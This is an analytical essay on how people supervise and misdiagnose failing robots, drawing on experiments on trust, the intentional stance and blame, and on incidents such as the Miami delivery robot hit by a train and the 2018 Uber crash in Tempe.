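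Trust in the robot's accuracy better explains the missed defects, and that trust would have been reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a failure after an unbroken run of successes by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 72 correct marks, the estimated chance that Panda would miss the next defect is 1 in 74. A student using this rule would expect the robot to miss about a third of a defect in the last quarter of the session, but it missed five. The robot's good record would have misled her, and a scanner with the same record could have done so just as easily.

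However, the researchers didn't measure how much students trusted Panda or whether they felt part of a team. The two explanations are also hard to separate by varying the robot's reliability, because people loaf more when their partner performs well.

The difference might have nothing to do with attitudes to the robot. For the first hour or so, students working after Panda had no unmarked defects to find, while students working alone kept finding defects and so stayed in practice. People tend to overlook things they rarely come across. The red marks may also have drawn students' eyes away from the rest of the board. If so, they would have missed just as many defects if the marks had come from an ordinary computer program.

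To separate these explanations, researchers could give three groups the same marked boards and tell one that a robot colleague made the marks, another that software did, and the third that another student did. If all three groups miss the same number of defects, the marks themselves or the rarity of unmarked defects would be enough to explain the result. If people miss more with the robot colleague but trust it no more than the software, treating it as a teammate probably matters. A fourth group could work with the robot colleague without seeing its marks, to test whether having a partner is enough to make people less attentive.

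This would still not address human-likeness. Panda is a robot arm without a face, and it worked behind a partition where the students could hear it but not see it. The experiment is evidence that people miss faults after an accurate machine has checked the work, but it is weaker evidence that they miss them because the machine seems human.

### After the first mistake

A supervisor who catches a machine making mistakes should check it more closely. Human-likeness could interfere with this if it makes people slower to lose trust. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. People's trust in the more human-like advisers fell less, especially when there was more uncertainty.

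De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience. It would help if a good adviser had made one unlucky error, but here the advice was getting worse, so people who kept trusting it were slower to recognise the decline. This result should worry supervisors most, but taking advice is different from watching for a failure. Following bad advice is an error of commission, whereas the students who overlooked unmarked defects made errors of omission, and a human-like face might affect one kind of error more than the other.

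The machine's behaviour may matter more than its looks. When the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might, most of the differences between them disappeared. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* supports this with a puzzle experiment in which 54 participants gave higher ratings to a robot that acknowledged its failures than to one that carried on as if nothing had happened. Their trust also fell less when the robot repeated the same failure than when it failed in different ways. A supervisor who gets used to such apologies might take silence to mean that all is well, but a robot would also be silent about a fault it hadn't detected. The main results are ratings, so they don't show whether people checked an apologetic robot less.

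More recent research suggests that an expressive robot can lose trust more easily. For *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had people talk face to face with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Fifty men met either a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, or one that said the same things without moving. A hidden operator controlled both. In each conversation, the men chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island and ranked some paintings, and Pepper tried to change their minds. It behaved well in the first two. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad arguments.

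Pepper's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half once it began making errors, and their trust ratings dropped sharply whether or not it was expressive. With the expressive robot, the errors also produced more activity in brain areas people use to think about other minds. Men with higher levels of the hormone oxytocin during its errors trusted it less and took its advice less often. The researchers write in Fortune (2026) that people become more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially an expressive one.

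Calling the men "suspicious" is an interpretation of these measurements. They may have been confused or annoyed, which would also make them work harder to understand the robot and less inclined to agree with it. The errors always came in the third conversation, when the men may have been tired of Pepper anyway. However, Topoglu and colleagues report small effects in the same direction from further analyses that varied the order. The clearest behavioural result was that the robot lost influence, and this happened with the motionless robot too.

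The kind of error may explain the apparent conflict with the earlier finding of trust resilience. De Visser and colleagues made the advice worse gradually, so people could excuse each mistake or fail to recognise it. Pepper suddenly became rude and illogical between one conversation and the next. An expressive robot encourages people to judge it by social standards, which might make them forgive a wrong answer but resent an interruption. An experiment could test this by having expressive and motionless versions of the same robot make either factual or social errors. Some participants would see the errors build up gradually, and others would see them start suddenly.

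None of the men had to monitor Pepper for faults, so it's unclear whether their wariness would have made them better supervisors. People can notice a robot interrupting them without being vigilant. But if the same robot politely passed a scratched circuit board as sound, its manner would give the supervisor no reason to recheck the board.

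## Does reading a fault as an intention lead to the wrong diagnosis?

A supervisor who notices that a robot is failing still has to work out why. If she decides that it is being stubborn when dirt is covering one of its sensors, she may act promptly but do the wrong thing. Describing a fault as a struggle matters in practice only if it leads her to mispredict the robot's next move or repair the wrong thing.

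### One fault, two readings

Suppose a warehouse robot drives into a cardboard box, backs off and drives into it again. Something is blocking its front sensor, so its software registers a clear path. One worker says, "It is determined to get past." Another says, "It does not detect the box."

The first worker is taking the intentional stance. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) quotes Dennett's instructions for it. You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The worker thinks the robot wants to reach the other side and believes a box is in the way. A rational agent wouldn't keep repeating what had just failed, so she expects the robot to try something new, such as going round the box. The second worker expects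 it to do the same thing again, and she knows to check the sensor.

The first worker can correct her mistake by watching the robot. Suppose she starts out 80 per cent sure that it is determined to get past. She thinks a determined robot would repeat the same attempt 30 per cent of the time, and a robot that couldn't detect the box would do so 95 per cent of the time. Her confidence should fall to about 56 per cent after one identical attempt, 29 per cent after two and 11 per cent after three. But if by "determined" she only means that the robot will keep going, she expects repetition under both explanations, and no number of failed attempts will change her mind.

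She might also move the box. This would hide her wrong diagnosis, because the robot would drive on and she would have no reason to think anything was still wrong. But the sensor would still be blocked, and the robot might run into someone's ankle next.

The first worker's mistake was crediting the robot with a belief that its sensor could not have given it, not using mental language as such. A worker who says "it doesn't know the box is there" also describes the robot as if it had a mind, but can predict repetition just as well as one who says "it does not detect the box".

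Datteri points out that people can also credit a robot with beliefs and desires without assuming that it will act sensibly on them. Someone who says "it wants to get past, but it's too stupid to go round" will expect another collision. Datteri argues that questionnaires about the intentional stance usually measure only whether people attribute mental states to a robot, not whether they think it is rational. If so, a high score on such a questionnaire is weak evidence of what a person expects a failing robot to do next.

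Interpreting a robot's behaviour in mental terms can even lead straight to the remedy. In one of Datteri's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery heads for its docking station in the kitchen. Its owner remembers leaving a bin in front of the station and moves the bin. She doesn't need to know how the robot works, because the problem is outside it.

Few people seem to mean it literally when they describe robots as having thoughts or intentions. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026), 66 Swedish speakers chose the statement that best matched their view of today's robots. Forty-seven chose the statement that robots "lack genuine thoughts and intentions", 16 said they didn't know, and three said robots have them. If mental language leads people to the wrong diagnosis, the cause is probably the predictions it encourages rather than a sincere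 belief in robot minds.

### Dennett on breakdowns

Dennett defends the intentional stance as a practical strategy. In his standard example, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, a chess program's next move is easier to predict by saying that the program "wants" to protect its queen than by describing its physical workings. This works because the programmers built the program to find good moves, so anyone who can work out a good move has a fair idea of what it will do.

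Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two lower-level strategies. In the design stance, you predict what a machine will do from what its makers designed it to do. In the physical stance, you predict it from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. The design stance works only while the parts function as intended. The intentional stance also requires the working parts to produce sensible behaviour together, so a blocked sensor can undermine both stances.

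Dennett recognised this limit in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he wrote that the physical stance is "generally reserved for instances of breakdown". His examples are a computer that doesn't answer questions because it isn't plugged in and one that doesn't work because it is full of flood water. On this view, people stop talking about what a machine wants once it has obviously broken, as the woman in Pittsburgh did when she said her delivery robot was stuck.

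But both of Dennett's examples are faults that anyone can find, and he says that the physical stance suits breakdowns whose cause is easy to locate. A bystander can't see a software loop or an overloaded processor. She may keep using a mental explanation because she has no other. She may also keep using it because she hasn't realised that anything has broken, since a robot pushing at a box looks much less broken than a computer under water.

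A supervisor may not need the physical stance to diagnose a collision. If she knows that the robot has a sensor for detecting obstacles, she can ask which part should have prevented the collision and suspect the sensor without knowing how it works. This is the design stance, and it is probably the most useful one for finding faults when the supervisor isn't an engineer.

### Misjudging what a robot perceives

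The worker's mistake about the box is an example of what Thellman and Ziemke call the perceptual belief problem, the difficulty of judging what a robot knows about its surroundings. They tested this in *Do You See what I See?* (2020) with videos of the humanoid robot Pepper. Someone put a ball in one of two baskets in front of the robot, drew a curtain between the robot and the baskets, and silently moved the ball to the other basket. The researchers used eye tracking to see which of Pepper's arms participants glanced at before the robot pointed to where the ball was supposed to be.

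When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who gave a measurable glance expected Pepper to point to the old basket. They reasonably assumed it couldn't see through the curtain. When the curtain was transparent, 6 of 10 expected it to point to the new basket and 4 to the old one.

The test with the transparent curtain is closer to the case of the blocked sensor, because a person in the robot's place would have seen what happened. If people automatically assumed that robots see whatever humans see, nearly all of them should have looked towards the new basket. They seem to have been unsure, although ten glances are too few to rule out a moderate tendency either way. Thellman and Ziemke also tested whether people expected Pepper to hear the ball being moved, but that result is hard to use because they report that all eight measurable glances went towards the old basket, yet conclude that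 people thought the robot had heard the move.

People's predictions improved quickly when they could watch what the robot did. In a further experiment, Pepper behaved as if it could see through the opaque curtain but not the transparent one. Only 26 per cent of predictions were correct on the first trial, but 64 per cent were on the second and 69 per cent on the fifth. This suggests that one or two more collisions might be enough to correct the warehouse worker's mistake. However, Pepper could point to only one of two baskets, so it was obvious when a prediction had failed. A robot hitting a box again can be interpreted in more ways.

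Telling people what the robot could perceive was less clearly effective. People who were told predicted correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those who were not, but this difference could be due to chance. The difference was statistically significant only for the robot that could see through an opaque curtain. With about 37 predictions in each group, the lack of a significant overall difference is only weak evidence that the information is useless.

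Some people credit robots with sophisticated beliefs about human intentions. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched someone move a ball from one cup to another while Pepper, a robot, was looking away. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the person was deceiving it. These participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation. So a mistaken idea of what a robot knows can be associated with a difference in how people treat it.

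### Unable or unwilling?

People may respond very differently to a failure depending on whether they attribute it to a lack of effort or a lack of ability. The psychologist Bernard Weiner developed a theory of how this works when people judge each other. If a student studies hard and still fails a test, we tend to pity her and may offer to help, because she could not control the cause. If she fails because she went to a party instead of studying, we are more likely to blame her and may refuse to help.

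Applied to robots, the theory predicts that people will help a machine that seems to be trying and failing, but blame one that seems careless. The same fault could produce either impression. For example, a gripper that opens too early will drop a toy if the arm is still, but fling it across the room if the arm is swinging.

To test whether Weiner's theory extends to robots, van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 people seven short videos of NAO robots failing at tasks. In one video, a robot was supposed to put a toy giraffe in a box. In the version 31 participants saw, the giraffe fell from the robot's hands. The other 32 saw the robot grasp the giraffe properly and throw it away. The researchers meant the first version to show a lack of ability and the second to show a lack of effort.

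| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Robot seemed unable | Robot seemed not to make an effort |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.12 | 2.80 |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 |
| Anger | 2.30 | 2.48 |
| Pity | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| Wish to help the robot | 3.12 | 3.03 |
| Wish to put the robot away | 1.81 | 1.94 |

Only the differences in agency, blame and disappointment were statistically significant. People judged the throwing robot more as they would judge a lazy person, but they were about as willing to help it and no more inclined to put it away. A supervisor who misjudges a robot's effort may therefore still act the same way. However, participants only answered a questionnaire and did not have to help the robot in practice.

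Participants also blamed the robots only mildly, giving even the throwing robot an average of about 2 out of 5. They often refused to attribute human qualities to the robots at all. This refusal appeared in 44 per cent of the relevant answers about robots that seemed incapable and 26 per cent of those about robots that seemed not to try.

Van der Woerdt and Haselager suggest that the differences may instead have arisen because the throwing robot was less predictable. Participants found it more surprising, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in perceived agency shrank and the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared. This fits the earlier finding by Waytz and colleagues that people see more mind in unpredictable gadgets. But participants gave all their ratings at about the same time, so the analysis can't establish whether surprise made the robot seem like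 an agent or the reverse.

Throwing a toy also probably doesn't look like a lack of effort, since it takes at least as much effort as letting go. A robot that throws a toy giraffe away may look playful or stubborn rather than lazy. The researchers didn't check which of these impressions people had. They asked participants for the main cause of each failure, the question most relevant to diagnosis, but they included it to encourage people to watch carefully and based their conclusions on the ratings.

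### Slips, freezes and mistakes

People's predictions of what a robot will do after a failure are a better guide to their diagnosis than how much they blame it. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people to bet on whether a robot arm would put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants staked two dollars of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. The researchers combined these answers into a score from −5 (very confident in betting on the coin) to +5 (very confident in betting on the robot).

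| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it (a slip) | −3.40 |
| Moved towards the bottle, froze for 15 seconds and withdrew without it (a lapse) | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug (a mistake) | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin (a mistake) | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin (a mistake) | +0.19 |

People seem to have lost more confidence in a robot that fumbled the right object than in one that smoothly handled the wrong one. One participant who saw a stapler go into the bin believed in the robot's abilities but was not sure it would pick up the right item. However, the evidence that the type of failure matters is weak, because the result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.068, against a threshold of 0.05).

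The flask also complicates the comparison, because 42 per cent of the people who saw it go into the bin thought the robot had succeeded, although the plastic bottle was still on the table. They could hardly diagnose a failure they hadn't recognised. Violette and colleagues added the stapler and the marker to get clearer examples of mistakes.

Some participants who saw the marker go into the mug thought the robot was being disobedient. The struggle claim describes this kind of misreading. A warehouse manager who thought a robot had disobeyed her might repeat the order more firmly, when the real problem was that its software couldn't tell a marker from a bottle.

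Many more people may have erred in the opposite direction. The researchers asked whether the robot had had difficulty physically moving the bottle, and 95 of the 326 gave an answer that didn't match the video they saw. Most of the 95 reported a physical difficulty when the researchers had staged a freeze or a mistake. Someone who assumes a mechanical problem when the software has selected the wrong object might check the gripper instead of the camera, which would be a wrong diagnosis that didn't involve anthropomorphism. The question was loosely worded, though, and a person could fairly say that a robot that never moved the bottle had difficulty moving it.

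People also quickly trusted the robot again. After two further videos in which it succeeded, 95 per cent bet on it with at least moderate confidence. One wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved", but nobody in the videos had repaired anything. Two successes are weak evidence that an intermittent fault, such as a loose cable, has gone away. The arm had no real fault, because a person was controlling it remotely, but a supervisor who reasoned the same way could easily close a fault report too soon.

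### Does blaming the robot protect its makers?

A wrong diagnosis can also lead people to blame a robot for an accident and overlook the company that built it or the manager who neglected its maintenance. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) tested part of this idea by describing accidents that involved either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one scenario, a worker was repairing a conveyor belt in a car plant when the robot or machine impaled his shoulder with a metal rod it was moving along the production line. The two versions were identical except for the label.

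In the first study, 145 people each read eight such scenarios. On seven-point scales, they rated the robots slightly higher than the machines on agency (by 0.27 points) and blame (by 0.29). They blamed the manager responsible for safety equally in both cases. A second study with 143 people found similar differences in agency and blame. Participants blamed the robots even though they attributed almost no capacity for feeling to either the robots or the machines.

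One of the three questions in the blame score was whether the robot or machine had caused the accident, and people could answer yes without morally blaming it. The third study avoided this problem because its blame questions covered only moral responsibility and blameworthiness. The 282 participants read about a military robot that fired its machine gun during a raid in which a girl was fatally wounded. They blamed a sophisticated version of the robot more than a simpler one (3.53 against 2.95), but the robot's sophistication made no significant difference to how much they blamed the commanding officer (5.02 against 5.03) or the robot's operator (4.73 against 4.90).

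Participants in these studies blamed the robot a little more without blaming the humans less, and they always blamed the humans far more than the robot. This counts against the idea that blaming a robot excuses the people around it. Dawtry and Callan also cite research on cars in which greater autonomy reduced the blame on the driver but increased it on the manufacturer, so blame moved towards the people who might be able to fix the problem.

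Users may be more inclined to excuse themselves when a robot is highly autonomous. *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2022) reports an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people shifted blame for errors, but not credit for successes, to such a robot. A worker who loaded a robot badly might therefore blame the robot instead of checking her own work.

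Horstmann and Krämer's experiment suggests that people can know the cause of a robot's behaviour and still dislike the robot for it. The 394 participants read about the robot Pepper giving kind or harsh feedback during a quiz. They held Pepper more responsible when they thought it had generated the feedback itself than when they thought programmers had written it. But only the tone of the feedback directly affected how sociable they found Pepper. Disliking a robot is therefore poor evidence that someone has misunderstood why it failed.

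Dawtry and Callan's scenarios may underestimate the problem because participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, whereas an accident investigator has limited time. The scenarios also described the manager as directly responsible for safety, which a witness to a real accident might not consider. To see whether blame diverts attention, researchers could let participants request only one document after each accident, such as the robot's error log, its maintenance record or the manager's safety instructions.

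### Changing only the description

The experimental platform in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) could help test whether mental language itself causes wrong diagnoses. It simulates a small wheeled robot that drives around a bookshop or a flat. A language model describes the robot's behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions, of purposes, or of low-level operations. On its way to the wellness books, for example, the robot can report "I believe I know where I'm going", explain that the goal of its movement is to reach the shelf, or print a velocity command. The paper gives sample conversations but no results from participants.

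For this purpose, the simulated robot would need a fault. Researchers could block its sensor, have it drive repeatedly into a box, and ask viewers what it will do next and which part they would check. They would also need to give equal amounts of information in each style. In the sample conversations, the mental descriptions often name the robot's destination where the mechanical ones print coordinates, so people might understand the mental ones better for that reason alone. Four short messages would separate style from information:

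| Style | Message that omits the sensor reading | Message that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | "I am determined to reach the shelf." | "I believe the path is clear." |
| Mechanical | "Driving forward at 0.2 metres per second." | "Front sensor: no obstacle." |

If mental language misleads people, those who read the mental messages should make worse predictions in both columns. If information is what matters, the two messages that reveal the sensor reading should lead to about equally good predictions, and better ones than the other two. The second result seems more likely, at least when the robot describes itself accurately, because anyone who can see the box and reads "I believe the path is clear" has a good reason to check the sensor. Whether software agents explain their own errors accurately is a separate question.

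## What do incidents with deployed robots show?

In most of the experiments so far, people lost little or nothing by waiting. Failures outside the laboratory have destroyed robots and, in one case, killed a pedestrian, so they could show what people do when waiting can do serious harm. But nobody designed these failures as tests, and often the only records are a video, a few remarks and a statement from the manufacturer.

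### Faults reported as suicide or madness

In June 2024, the city council of Gumi, South Korea, announced that its robot administrative officer had fallen down a two-metre staircase and no longer functioned. The Californian startup Bear Robotics had built the robot, which could call a lift and travel between floors. It worked from 9 am to 6 pm and had its own civil service card, according to NDTV.

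A council official told the news agency AFP that witnesses had seen the robot "circling in one spot as if something was there" before it fell. AFP's report, published in The Star as *South Korea administrative robot defunct after apparent suicide* (2024), first says that the robot threw itself down the stairs, then that it apparently fell. Three days later, the Washington Examiner's *Robot commits suicide* (2024) said that a "depressed" cyborg had hurled itself down them. It also said that the official had personally seen the circling, and it dated the fall to Wednesday, which was the day of the announcement. AFP had dated the fall to the previous week.

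The remark that the robot circled "as if something was there" is more useful than the headlines because it could be a good description of a sensor fault. A robot that detects an obstacle where there is none might keep turning away from an empty patch of floor, though this is only a guess. Officials suspected a navigation error, a failed sensor or a programming bug. The council collected the pieces for Bear Robotics to analyse, but neither seems to have published a finding.

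Anyone who saw the robot circling had a chance to stop it or call someone. We don't know how long it circled, how close it was to the stairs, or whether the witnesses knew how to switch it off, so we can't tell whether there was an avoidable delay. Talk of suicide probably didn't delay anyone, because it seems to have started after the fall.

The order of events is clearer in an earlier case. On 17 July 2017, a Knightscope K5 security robot went into a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and shopping complex in Washington, DC. According to *When Robot Face-Plants In Fountain, Onlookers Show Humanity*, an NPR report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, onlookers found the robot already floating face-down, so they could not have prevented the fall, whatever they thought of the robot. Another report in the AI Incident Database (2017) describes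 photographs of people trying to work out how to rescue it.

Bilal Farooqui, who worked in the building, made the best-known comment in a tweet quoted in International Business Times' *Robot Suicide?*: "We were promised flying cars, instead we got suicidal robots." Knightscope later retrieved the robot's data and concluded that it had skidded on a loose brick surface, which its software had failed to detect as uneven. The Independent reported this finding but still described the robot as "drowning". The company had also joked about the fall on Twitter, according to 404 Media's *the roboguard revolution is short circuiting*.

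These are weak examples of the struggle claim, since the people who talked about suicide were mostly joking. Xataka On's *A South Korean Local Government Hired an AI Robot for Administrative Tasks* quotes one South Korean comment, "That's how scary overwork is", which is about human jobs. The organisations responsible also treated the robots as broken machines. Gumi's council sent the parts for analysis, and Knightscope read the data and supplied a replacement within 48 hours. The joke may still mislead people who come across it later, because the AI Incident Database's title for the Washington case describes the robot as drowning itself and leaves out the bricks.

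An owner can make the same kind of joke while knowing the cause. In 2025, a developer of remotely piloted fighting robots posted a clip of a Unitree H1 humanoid robot thrashing and wrote that "our humanoid robot boy DeREK completely lost his mind". He later explained that his team had run a control program for the whole body while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such a program probably relies on the floor to push back when the robot shifts its weight, so its corrections would not have worked in mid-air. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports that nobody has independently verified the clip. The owner had also asked people to make it go viral so that he could pay for repairs, which gave him a reason to choose an entertaining caption. The same article mentions another H1 thrashing in a Chinese factory that May, but gives no cause.

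Robots can also attract attention without anyone attributing a motive to them. On 28 September 2026, a police patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, ran into a folding table in a station square and broke about 20 flower pots. Photographs spread widely online. Within three days, 김 (2026) explained in *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'* that the robot had not recognised the lower part of the table as an obstacle. The robot's video goes to a control room at the local police station, but it is unclear whether anybody there was watching or could have stopped the robot in time.

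### Fifteen minutes on a railway line

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Coco Robotics delivery robot stopped on a railway line in Miami, and a Brightline passenger train hit and destroyed it. Guillermo Dapelo, who was walking his dogs, filmed the collision. He said the robot had been stuck for about 15 minutes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026). In the video, he says, "Oh it's gonna crash it."

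Dapelo said that an Uber Eats courier had contacted Coco to tell the company where the robot was, and that the train came within minutes, as reported in Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026). If both of his estimates are right, the robot may have been on the line for about ten minutes before the courier got in touch. We don't know when the courier arrived, though, so this doesn't show that the courier delayed.

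Coco itself may have known sooner. After the collision, it emphasised its safety protocols and monitoring, according to NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami*. But the company also said that the robot had suffered a "rare hardware failure", as quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). If the failure was in the motors, a remote supervisor could have seen the problem without being able to drive the robot away. The supervisor would then have needed to call the railway, which could try to stop the train. It is unclear whether anybody called.

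There is little sign that sympathy for the robot, or a belief that it was trying, stopped anyone from intervening. The robot was motionless, so it showed none of the usual signs of effort, and Dapelo's words suggest that he expected a collision rather than an escape. People also had good reason not to step onto a railway line to save a machine. The language attributing a mind to the robot came from the press. Landymore wrote in *On the Rails* that it "decided to take a breather" and did not heed the train's horn. He wrote this after the collision, so it could not have affected whether anyone intervened.

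The case shows why someone might wait too long to intervene even without anthropomorphising the robot. In the hospital doorway example, the damage grew steadily, but a robot on a railway line causes no damage until a train arrives, and then all of it happens at once. Someone who has watched the robot sit there harmlessly for ten minutes may feel that the situation is stable, although the danger has not diminished.

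Reports disagree about whether people had time to act. Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) says bystanders could not intervene, which is hard to reconcile with a 15-minute wait unless they were afraid of the tracks or arrived late. It also places the collision in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday, whereas the other reports place it in Miami on a Thursday. Either there were two similar collisions or somebody got the details wrong. One resident told the station, "I'm glad it's just a robot", which does not suggest excessive sympathy for it.

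### The colonel and the mine robot

In the most famous story about sympathy for a damaged robot, a person intervened early. In 2007, the journalist Joel Garreau described in the Washington Post a test of a mine-clearing robot designed by Mark Tilden, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The robot, about five feet long and modelled on a stick insect, cleared mines by stepping on them, losing a leg with each explosion and carrying on with the others. In New Atlas's retelling, it was down to one leg and hobbling towards the next mine when an army colonel ordered Tilden to stop, calling the demonstration inhumane.

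This conflicts with the delay claim, since the colonel apparently stopped the machine sooner because he felt sorry for it. In the experiments on switching off robots, sympathy seemed to have the opposite effect, if it had any. The effect probably depends on what stopping would do to the machine. Some of the people who left Nao on didn't want to act against its will, whereas the colonel could see his order as ending the mine robot's suffering. Sympathy might therefore make a supervisor quicker to halt a robot that seems to be in pain and slower to halt one that seems to want to finish.

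The robot was also expected to lose legs, so losing them was not a malfunction in the usual sense. Tilden (1995), in *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines*, proposed machines that would keep working after losing several limbs. A colonel who stopped the test early on would therefore have interrupted a machine that was doing its job. However, the same paper gives three legs as the minimum for a walking robot, so by the time only one was left, there may have been little more to learn by continuing the test. Tilden also wrote that the machines could be considered alive in the way that ants are, but were not intelligent enough to understand that they were in a minefield or to wish they were elsewhere.

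People often repeat this story, but it is poorly sourced. It seems to rest on Tilden's own recollection, the colonel is unnamed, and no official record of the test has come to light. Garreau set the scene at the army's proving ground in Yuma, Arizona, and Tilden, writing as MWT (1998) in *living biomech machines*, listed Yuma among his sources of interest and funding. This makes it plausible that a test took place there, but doesn't confirm what the colonel said or felt.

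Tilden told The Independent that a minesweeping robot must not look cute, because people would grow fond of it and refuse to use it on mines. Their refusal would keep a working robot out of use and perhaps leave mines in place that could hurt someone else. This is a different problem from slow intervention when a robot fails.

### A supervisor who wasn't looking

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the driver's seat was a supervisor whose job was to watch the road and take control in an emergency. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

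The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the supervisor:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | First detects Herzberg | Looking down |
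| 3.9 | Car leaves a curve and Herzberg is in the road ahead | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision but holds back braking for a second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Car still heading for Herzberg | Starts to steer |

The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not correctly predict her path. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard when braking could soften a collision but not prevent it, and relied on the supervisor to take over.

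The car was travelling at more than 40 miles an hour, and an attentive driver could have seen that something was wrong about 3.9 seconds before impact, when it left the curve. The supervisor started to steer only in the last fiftieth of a second. She was looking down for nearly three of those 3.9 seconds and reacted about one second after looking up, as one would expect if the problem was a failure to notice. By the NTSB's calculation, braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped the car in time.

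She had also intervened earlier in the trip when she knew she had to. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

The operator wasn't looking because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a video throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the place where she had put the phone, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes or so. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Unlike the distraction, which was recorded on camera, the complacency is an inference about why she felt able to look away. It is a reasonable inference, because she had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control. Uber had made matters worse by removing the second operator from its test cars about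 five months earlier and rarely reviewing the video from inside them.

Nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that the supervisor saw the car as human-like or thought it was trying to avoid Herzberg. Her phone use is enough to explain her slow response. It would still have been enough if Uber had given the car a name and a friendly voice, like the simulated car Iris, but people might then have been tempted to blame the voice.

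### How failures become records

The Tempe investigators could separate noticing from reacting because they had video of the supervisor, her phone records and the car's data. Most incidents with delivery robots leave no such records. Thirteen days after the Miami collision, Congressman Jimmy Patronis asked the NTSB in a letter whether the collision had triggered any reporting requirement and whether the agency planned to investigate. Patronis (2026) worried that a future collision could be far more severe, but a robot that injures nobody may never be investigated in enough detail to show why people waited.

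Public databases fill only part of the gap. The AI Incident Database added its entry on the Miami collision in April, eleven weeks after it happened, drawing on local and secondary news reports. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of the same event. Both help establish what kind of machine failed and who was hurt, but learning when Dapelo or the courier first saw the robot, what they thought it would do next, and why they did or did not act would require asking them. Two entries that repeat one company's explanation also don't independently confirm it.

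Another problem with viral videos is that people choose what to post. Suppose that 1,000 robots fail in public and half of them seem to be trying. In each half, people respond slowly to 50 failures and quickly to 450, so apparent effort makes no difference to response time. Now suppose that onlookers post 40 per cent of the slow responses to robots that seem to be trying, because these make the best videos, but only 4 per cent of the other slow responses and 2 per cent of the quick ones. Viewers will see 29 videos of robots that seem to be trying, 20 of them with slow responses, and 11 videos of other robots, two of them with slow responses. If they relied on these videos, they would conclude that apparent effort makes people respond much more slowly, when the difference came entirely from what people chose to post.

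Long delays are also more likely to be filmed. A bystander who pushes a robot free in five seconds is unlikely to have her phone out, but people have plenty of time to record a robot that sits on a railway line for fifteen minutes. Collections of incidents will therefore overrepresent long delays, whatever caused them.

Captions can't make up for this, because people usually write them after they know how the incident ended, and may know very little about the machine. In September 2026, a clip from a Russian electronics store appeared to show a humanoid robot kicking a man who had pushed it. Some viewers claimed that the robot was defending itself, while others wondered whether somebody was controlling it remotely, according to *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026). Because the cause hasn't been established, we can't tell from the clip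 which viewers misread it. What people say during a failure, like Dapelo's words on the video from Miami, is better evidence of what they expected at the time.

Interviews would help, but people's memories and motives can distort what they say, especially after a death. The Tempe supervisor told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The camera had recorded her putting the phone in the centre console, and data from the tablet showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

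## What happens when a software agent describes its own failure as a struggle?

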